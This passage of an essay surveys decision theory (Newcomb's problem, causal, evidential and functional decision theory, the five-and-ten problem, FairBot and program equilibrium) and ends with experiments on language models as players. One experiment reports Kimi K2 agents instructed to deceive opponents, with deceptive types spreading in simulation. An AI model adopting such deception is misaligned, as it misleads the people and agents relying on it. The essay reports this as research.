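- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

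So she takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that the opaque box is already full or empty. Let *p* be her probability that it is full. Taking only the opaque box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both adds $1,000 whatever *p* is, so she takes both and usually finds the opaque box empty. Defenders of CDT reply that she could not have filled it by choosing differently, and that the predictor rewards irrational people.

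If the predictor were perfect, nobody would leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing. J. Howard Sobel argued that an agent who knows the predictor can't be wrong can't consistently think that both choices are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, reply that if this were right, nobody who believes in determinism could ever think that she has a choice, because the past and the laws would be like an infallible predictor of every decision. A compatibilist therefore has no more reason to think that a perfect predictor rules out choice than to think that determinism does. A perfect record also doesn't show that determinism is true, since the predictor may have been lucky or may have met only people with very settled habits.

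### A bet on the distant past

Many philosophers are content to take both boxes. Far fewer are content with what CDT seems to recommend in a case that Arif Ahmed describes in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, and she must choose between two bets on a proposition P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

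An agent is offered two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now takes Bet 2. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1, and if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She should obviously take Bet 2. But nothing she does now affects 10 million BC, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) therefore takes Bet 1 and is certain to lose $1.

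This result follows from Lewis's account of counterfactuals. Suppose P is true, so that Suzie takes Bet 2. In the closest world where she takes Bet 1, the distant past is the same and P is still true, but a small miracle changes her choice and she wins $10. So it is true that if she had taken Bet 1, she would have won $10, and CDT gives that win some weight even though Suzie knows it can't happen unless a law is broken. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting against the laws of nature. He tried the case on people in seminars and pubs, and all of them preferred Bet 2. The defenders of CDT among them insisted that CDT must somehow recommend Bet 2 as well.

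A computer program could face the same problem without any mention of prehistory. Let P be the proposition that the program's code returns "Bet 2" on this input. The code was written before the bet, so a program following CDT could reason just as Suzie does.

Sandgren and Williamson repair CDT by adding two steps before the usual calculation:

1. Cross out every outcome that you know would require a broken law. For Suzie, these are winning $10 and losing $10.
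2. For each option, recalculate the probabilities using only the outcomes that remain.
3. Choose the option with the highest expected value.

Bet 1 is now worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so Suzie takes Bet 2. (Sandgren and Williamson enter the $1 loss as a gain in their table, although they call it a cost in their text, as Ahmed does in his. Bet 2 is still worth more because they raise its prize to $2.) In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know of any outcome that would require a broken law, so she still takes both boxes. Boris Kment also aims to get both cases right in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*. In his account, Suzie should evaluate each bet assuming that it is compatible with everything her decision does not causally affect.

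Sobel and James Joyce would rather say that Suzie faces no real decision. Joyce thinks that an agent who divides up the possibilities so finely that each one settles her act is working out what she will do, not choosing it. Sandgren and Williamson reply with a case that has three options and three possible pasts, where each past rules out exactly one option. Option A pays $100 in the past that rules it out and nothing in the others. Options B and C each pay $10 in any past that allows them. Every past leaves two options open, so even Joyce and Sobel should count this as a decision. Yet standard CDT recommends A if the agent is confident enough that she is in the past where A is impossible.

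The repair is less clear when the agent is only 99 percent sure that an outcome would require a broken law. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty or setting some lower threshold, but don't choose between them. The choice matters for software because if a predictor runs an exact copy of a program on the same input, the two can differ only through a hardware fault, which is unlikely but breaks no law. If certainty is required, the program should apparently take both boxes. With a lower threshold, it might have to ignore the chance of a fault and take only one.

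CDT also has trouble with bets on the laws themselves, as in Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Suppose you must affirm or deny that Newton's laws are true without exception, and you think they probably are. If you want to be right, you should affirm. But if the laws are true and you are going to affirm them, then on Lewis's account a denial would have taken a small miracle, which would have made the laws false and your denial correct. A denial is also correct if the laws are false anyway. So CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals favours denial, even if you are 99 percent sure that the laws are true. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024) defends CDT by treating laws as a kind of predictor. It rejects Elga's assumption that a causal decision theorist must evaluate both of his cases by counterfactual supposition from the same starting beliefs.

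We could instead keep the laws and let the past vary. Schwarz's *Fixing the Past and the Laws* mentions Cian Dorr's view that the past would have been different if we had acted otherwise. Ahmed, who favours EDT, suggests that a decision is less like a fork in a road than a choice between roads that were always separate. The possible pasts usually differ only in microscopic details that nobody cares about, but Suzie's case is unusual because she has bet on them.

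### Cutting the act off from its causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method for calculating the effects of an act that makes CDT precise enough to program. The agent draws a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, her predisposition has arrows to her act and to the prediction, and the prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box. Her act and the contents both have arrows to her winnings. To work out what would happen if she took one box, she takes three steps:

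1. She cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her act.
2. She sets the act to "one box".
3. She recalculates only what lies downstream of the act, which is her winnings.

If we change only the agent's act and what the act causes, an earlier prediction of the act stays the same, because the act didn't cause it. Pearl calls this kind of change an intervention. It treats the act as free of its causes, though the agent doesn't have to believe that it is. Medical researchers do something similar when they assign a drug by coin toss, so that patients' reasons for wanting it can't distort the result.

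This can go badly wrong if somebody else's behaviour depends on the causes that the agent has cut away. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a deterministic world in which Death perfectly predicts whether a woman will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for her there. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her. Someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict, which would give her a 50 percent chance of survival. If she follows CDT, she declines. She knows that without the coin she will die wherever she goes, but her calculation treats Death's location as independent of hers. It therefore already gives her at least a 50 percent chance of survival in one of the cities, so the coin seems to add nothing.

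### Changing what the algorithm returns

Yudkowsky instead intervenes at a different point in the graph. The agent chooses as though she controlled the output of the computation she is running, everywhere that computation runs. He proposed this approach, timeless decision theory, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and developed it in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI. He and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, later developed the idea into functional decision theory (FDT).

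FDT relies on a relation called subjunctive dependence. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world are adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both displays depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, so if one had been a different colour, you could not infer anything about the colour of the other.

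In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is like the second calculator. An FDT agent therefore adds her decision procedure's output to the graph, with arrows to her act and to the prediction, and intervenes there:

- If she sets the output to "one box", she takes one box, and the opaque box is 99 percent likely to be full. This is worth $990,000.
- If she sets it to "both boxes", she takes both, and the opaque box is only 1 percent likely to be full. This is worth $11,000.

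These are EDT's figures, but FDT and EDT disagree when an act is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's procedure. Suppose an honest predictor knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. She sends you a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house is clean and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is clean. An FDT agent refuses, because the output of its procedure does not affect whether the house has termites. A CDT agent also refuses.

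Functional decision theory (FDT) applies most directly to software. In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a prisoner's dilemma between two perfect copies of a deterministic program, given the same inputs. Whatever the other does, each copy does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that follows causal decision theory defects, and so does its copy. An FDT agent cooperates because it treats the two moves as one output. Carlsmith thinks the example shows that you can move an arm in another room just by moving your own, though he finds this very strange.

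Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) considers an AI that knows its own source code and must choose what to output given its memories and sensory data. Dai's approach became updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations. Agents that follow functional decision theory (FDT) behave similarly. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and an FDT agent sees $1 million in one box, it still leaves the $1,000 in the other, because the predictor puts in the million only for agents that would do that.

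FDT should also favour Bet 2 in Ahmed's case, because whether the ancient world was going to lead to Bet 2 depends on what Suzie's procedure returns. The main theories then compare as follows:

| Theory | What changes when the agent supposes she acts otherwise | Newcomb's problem | Betting on the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | A law, just before the act | Both boxes | Bet 1 |
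| Sandgren and Williamson's CDT | The same, but she ignores outcomes that she knows would need a broken law | Both boxes | Bet 2 |
| EDT | Whatever her act is evidence about, including the past | One box | Bet 2 |
| FDT | Her procedure's output and everything that depends on it | One box | Bet 2 |

### Control over a fixed function

Yudkowsky describes "logical control" as essentially the idea in his free will posts *Timeless Control* and *Thou Art Physics*, with mathematics in place of physics. On this view, Drescher's property P, for example, is the output of a fixed function that contains Drescher's own decision, so he controls it by deciding. Yudkowsky has written that someone who understands those posts and then formalises timeless decision theory will have no questions left about free will.

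Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious in their paper, where they recommend FDT without asking anyone to accept a doctrine of free will. They answer the objection that nobody can control a mathematical function by replying that CDT has the same problem. A deterministic agent can take only one action, just as a function can have only one output for a given input, and in both cases the agent does better by imagining alternatives.

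This reply is only partly convincing. Lewis can describe a possible world in which the bidder raises her hand, but there is no possible world in which 6288 and 1048 add up to 3159. An FDT agent who imagines her procedure returning something else is using a logical counterfactual, one whose "if" part is logically impossible. But some defenders of CDT are willing to use impossibilities too. Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes impossible worlds as one way to handle bets on the laws.

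### Objections to FDT

FDT sometimes recommends acts that look disastrous at the moment of acting. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she makes this prediction wrongly for 0.09 percent of people who would refuse. People who would pay are always blackmailed and lose $1,000, while people who would refuse lose $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after the blackmail letter has arrived and the program is running, when refusing leaves the agent $999,000 worse off than paying would.

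Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, because agents like her rarely receive such letters and do better on average. But it isn't obvious that the average determines what is rational for someone who has received one. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, criticises the same kind of argument for EDT. He points out that for almost any two theories, we can find cases where one does better on average and cases where the other does. Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid this by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, in which outcomes depend on what agents do and not on how they decide, but they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent, outcomes depend only on behaviour, but the FDT agent always loses.

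Schwarz raises a more basic problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate what is probable on the supposition that a function returns something it doesn't. They agree, and for now they assume that the agent starts with a correct graph of what depends on what. Schwarz also asks why the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible, when she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible.

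Schwarz's alternative works well if the predictor examines the agent herself, because a different kind of agent would have led to a different prediction. It works less well if the predictor has a stored copy of the agent's program, because supposing that the agent runs different code does not change what the copy returns. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal and rejected it for this reason. For the prediction to match the choice, the agent would also have to suppose that the copy behaves differently, which means supposing that her actual code returns something else.

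## Agents that can prove facts about their own program

An agent that can read its own code may be able to work out what it will do, and it then has to reason about acts it knows it won't perform. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces this problem through two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. To him, the game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so he can compare what each press would lead to and choose the best. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve, so her action is another fact about that world rather than an input to it.

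The usual theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, considers every computable environment it might be in. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any of those environments. Emmy is an embedded agent. She is smaller than her world and made of the same parts, and other agents can predict her. She will take only one action, so Demski and Garrabrant ask what it could mean for her to choose an action that is better than the rest.

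### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10, her probability for taking the $5 is zero. The usual formula then gives her no answer about what would happen if she took it:

P(outcome | take $5) = P(outcome and take $5) / P(take $5) = 0/0

Things can go worse for an agent that relies on proofs. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent and a simple universe, each of which can refer to the other's code:

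```
agent():
    spend a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
         if agent() = 10 then universe() = y"
    if there is a proof with x greater than y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

universe():
    return whatever agent() returns
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it always returns 5, although it seems that it would find no such proof and return 10. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when P is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. Let P be the sentence "if the agent returns 5 the universe returns 5, and if the agent returns 10 the universe returns 0".

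1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and returns 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The universe also returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not return 10. In classical logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can check this reasoning, because it only concerns the two programs.
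5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's belief about the $10 a spurious counterfactual. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More thinking wouldn't correct the belief, since the proof is valid.

The sentence that goes wrong has the form "if my output were B, then Y would follow", and Yudkowsky's account of choice depends on sentences like this. His kind of planner, which plans as Alexei does, gets them right because its map shows where each movement leads and leaves out the program that picks the movement.

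### "Could" as the lack of a proof

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (cousin_it, 2010) used the same kind of "if" sentence with more success. It describes a deterministic world program that calls a deterministic agent and returns a payoff. The agent can read both programs. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, that returning a certain action implies a certain payoff, then returns the action with the highest payoff it found. In Newcomb's problem, it easily proves that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and that taking both implies $1,000, so it takes one box.

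This agent seems to be safe from the $5 error. If it could prove that it won't take both boxes, it could also prove that taking both implies any payoff, including a billion dollars. It would then take both boxes and contradict its own proof. So as long as arithmetic is consistent, the agent can't prove while it is choosing that it won't take one of its other options, and in that sense it "could" take any of them. In the comments, the author agreed that the post can be read as a formal version of Yudkowsky's answer about free will.

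A commenter noticed that the argument guarantees the truth of what the agent proves only for the action it takes. Suppose a world pays $1,000 for action 1 and $5 for action 2, and an agent relies on a module that estimates the probability of sentences like "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $1." The module assigns high probability to that sentence and to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets $5," so the agent takes action 2. Both sentences are then true, the first because the agent did not take action 1, so the module's estimates were accurate even though they led the agent to the worse action.

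In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein found a related weakness. They first consider the kind of graph that FDT requires, but nobody knows how to build one from a description of the world. A method for doing so would have to recognise the agent's algorithm even when someone has rewritten it in another programming language, and handle opponents who copy the agent only 80 percent of the time.

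Searching for proofs doesn't require the graph, because a proof can follow the agent's program wherever it occurs, but it can give absurd results about *other* programs. In one example, a program always returns "low" although "high" would have the best outcome. If the proof search considers "medium" first, it recommends "medium", because the program provably never returns "medium" and so "if it returned medium, the best outcome would follow" is trivially true. For the same reason, an engineer couldn't use this method to find out what would have happened if the loan program had approved an applicant whom it provably refuses.

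### Doubt, randomness and defiance

One suggested fix is to make the agent less certain of what it will do, since it may know its code perfectly but can't know that its hardware will work. Demski and Garrabrant reply with the case of an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. It therefore expects going right to be a disaster, and goes left. Its probabilities are now well defined, but its estimate for going right reflects the effects of broken hardware rather than what the right path is like.

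Another repair is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. This often works if the agent faces similar choices many times and can't predict when it will act randomly. But an action taken as a random exception can have different results from the same action taken routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. The interviewer wouldn't hire an agent that routinely steals, but a single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would dismiss it as an anomaly.

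In the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an online version of this part of the survey, Garrabrant adds that an exploring agent will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. A reader proposed giving each action an infinitely small probability instead, so that the agent avoids dividing by zero without ever really exploring. Garrabrant answered that a source of randomness that affects only the agent's act amounts to a causal intervention. The agent would then follow CDT and have CDT's problems when someone else is running the same code.

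The third repair is to have the agent take any action it proves it won't take. Researchers call this the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. It makes the agent resemble Ismael's box, except that the agent falsifies its own predictions. If its reasoning is consistent, it can never prove that it won't take the $10, and the $5 error disappears. In the same comments, Vladimir Nesov defends the idea that an agent "can" act against what it has worked out about itself. If it does, the situation in which it worked this out was never possible.

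Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which presents a result by Sam Eisenstat, shows how the chicken rule fails. An agent gains 10 points by crossing a bridge, loses 10 if a troll blows the bridge up, and gets 0 for staying where it is. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Otherwise the agent takes whichever action has the higher expected value. The agent can reason as follows:

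1. Suppose I can prove that crossing costs me 10 points. Then I expect to do better by staying.
2. If I cross anyway, it can only be because of the chicken rule.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does cost me 10 points.
4. So if I can prove that crossing costs me 10 points, it really does.
5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing costs me 10 points.

So the agent stays. It would stay even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that crossing would blow up the bridge. A version of the agent that learns and explores can cross safely for a long time, then discover this proof and stop crossing. A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid the trap if it starts out optimistic about crossing.

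One commenter thought the agent was sane, since an agent that crosses only after proving that crossing is safe would have had to prove its own consistency, which no consistent system can do. Demski compared the agent to a chess player who assumes that she would make a certain move only if she were mad, and that she would then play the rest of the game badly. Such a player can't find out whether the move is good. Demski's point seems right, and it applies equally to the cosmic ray. To evaluate an option, an agent has to ask what the option leads to, without first asking what would have to be wrong with the agent for it to take that option.

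### Is it the wrong kind of "if"?

People take the $10 without any of this machinery, so perhaps agents just make counterfactuals up and there are no correct ones. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this may be so, but they think the puzzle remains, because intelligent agents do something when they compare options and nobody can yet write down what it is. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may imagine that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does her no harm, because she still takes the $10. A formal agent can hold an equally absurd belief about taking the $10, and take the $5 as a result.

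Others on LessWrong think the five-and-ten problem is a fault in one method, which uses the "if" of logic where a decision needs the "if" of counterfactuals. That looks correct, but the standard theory of counterfactuals doesn't solve the problem. Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson who wrote with Sandgren) explains in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that on the orthodox view every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is true. So "if this program had returned 10, it would have got nothing" is still true whenever the program returns 5. Yet some of these counterfactuals seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that we could sensibly describe how internet security would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), even after someone had proved that it doesn't.

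*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* avoids impossible suppositions by changing the program. The agent asks what the universe would return if it contained a different agent, identical except that it returns 10 in this situation. The post compares this with a professor considering slashing his own tyres. If he did it, he would presumably have an excellent reason, but that isn't evidence that doing it now would be a good idea. The substitution solves the five-and-ten problem. A commenter replied that it is basically causal decision theory, and it does have trouble when other agents can read the original program.

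### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 for games in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code and then picks a move. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player nothing. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, they get $2 each. A player who switches to a different program gets at most $1, because the other player's program then defects.

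This cooperation is fragile. As Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a sturdier program called FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    look for a proof that opponent(FairBot) = cooperate
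    if there is one: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each one's action seems to depend on the other's. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation would both be consistent with the condition each one checks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows how Löb's theorem settles the question. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

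1. If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true.
2. The proof system can verify this from FairBot's code, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, it proves P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The same theorem made the other agent take the $5. In both cases, an agent makes a proof's conclusion true by acting on the proof. The agent that takes the $5 loses money by doing this, while the two FairBots each earn $1 more than they would if both defected. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It can cooperate with FairBots written in other programming languages, and with some that use a different proof system. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it would earn more by defecting.

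Real programs can't search forever. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Critch and colleagues had shown that two copies of this program cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though no short proof could contain an endless chain of "I can prove that you can prove that I can prove". Duclaux and colleagues confirmed this result with the proof checker Lean. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, programs received only partial information about each other, and more information led to more cooperation.

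The substitution method fails against a stricter relative of FairBot that cooperates only if its own cooperation is what makes its opponent cooperate. An agent using substitution imagines replacing itself with a program that always cooperates, and then with one that always defects. The strict program would defect against both, so the agent concludes that it can't win cooperation and defects, as *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* concedes. What the agent "could" bring about depends on how it reaches its move, but substitution removes that process.

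### Language models as players

In practice, it has been hard to write programs that analyse each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three entries in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are better at this kind of analysis. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code.

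They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair rewrote their programs over ten rounds, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The researchers used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the honest and the deceptive types could take over and remain stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers won.

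None of these agents relied on formal proofs. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less later, when they mostly responded to how the opponent had played. So the experiment shows that models can read strategies and adapt to them, but it does not test proof-based cooperation like FairBot's.

Glass used strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. In each round, one player either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 determines which by reading both players' strategies and judging what the deciding player's strategy implies. Nine strategies played every combination, including against themselves. The winner was "Mirror", which shares with exactly those who would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Two Mirrors face the same circularity as two FairBots, and the model judged that they would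 share, though it had no theorem to settle the matter. Always taking did badly partly because, among the strategies Glass chose, only always sharing would share with it. The payoffs also favored sharing, since with a sum of 60, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one.

### Later accounts of "could"

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, start with a table in which each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each cell is the world that results. The agent can ensure an outcome if some row leads to it in every column. The rows define what the agent could do, so no proof is needed. But someone has to divide the world into an agent and an environment before drawing the table, and Demski and Garrabrant had already remarked that most of the difficulty is in making this division.

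Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, tries to do without logical counterfactuals in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code, takes action X, and later confirms that this code always returns X. The robot still wants to say that it could have taken Y. One option, which Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if it had. On this view, the robot had several possible actions only while it was uncertain what it would do. Nonrealism is close to Yudkowsky's view, but it makes it hard for anyone who already knows what the robot did to judge whether it chose well, and it doesn't fix the $5 error.

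Taylor came to prefer a different answer, that the robot would have had different source code if it had taken Y. She applies this to the robot's whole policy, meaning what it would do after each possible observation. A card game in *Embedded Agency* shows why policies matter. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing, but if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, which costs her $1. She loses 50 cents on average with that policy, but only 25 if she never shows her card.

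Taylor's proposal supposes that the programmers would have written a different program, so no program has to return something it doesn't return. This resembles Dorr's view that the past would have been different. It might also help with predictors who keep a copy of the agent's code, since they would have copied different code. A commenter objected that the worlds in which a well-trained agent has different code may be very strange. Suppose going left has always paid $10 and going right pays $5. The most likely world in which the agent's code goes right might be one where going right pays $100, and the agent would then go right for a bad reason. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to suppose that a program built to maximise money would go right when left pays more. Both points seem fair, and Taylor says the theory is not yet worked out.

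The same commenter suggested treating the probability of an outcome given an act as basic, as Hájek recommends, instead of calculating it by division. An agent could then have sensible expectations about an act to which it gives no probability, and might avoid both the $5 error and the troll.

In a separate essay on free will, Taylor argues that "I will take action A" can never be a law of nature for the agent who believes it, because she can falsify it by doing something else. A critic answered that she falsifies it only if she actually does something else. Determinism is therefore compatible with Taylor's point, which concerns how an agent must treat her options while deciding, rather than what physics allows.

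Recent work relies less on proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents will preserve their own properties over time. Löb's theorem had blocked progress on this question for agents that must prove their actions are good. They avoid this obstacle by studying agents that maximise expected utility instead. But assigning probabilities doesn't settle what "could" means, since the agent that refuses to cross the troll's bridge assigns them too.

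*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) requires the theorist to state, as an assumption, what "if I acted otherwise" means. Ordinary game theory assumes that if one player changed her policy, the others would keep theirs. The paper replaces this assumption with an explicit description of how the players' policies are related. Under one such description, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played once. This approach avoids the $5 error because the theorist supplies the counterfactuals that Emmy would otherwise have to work out herself.
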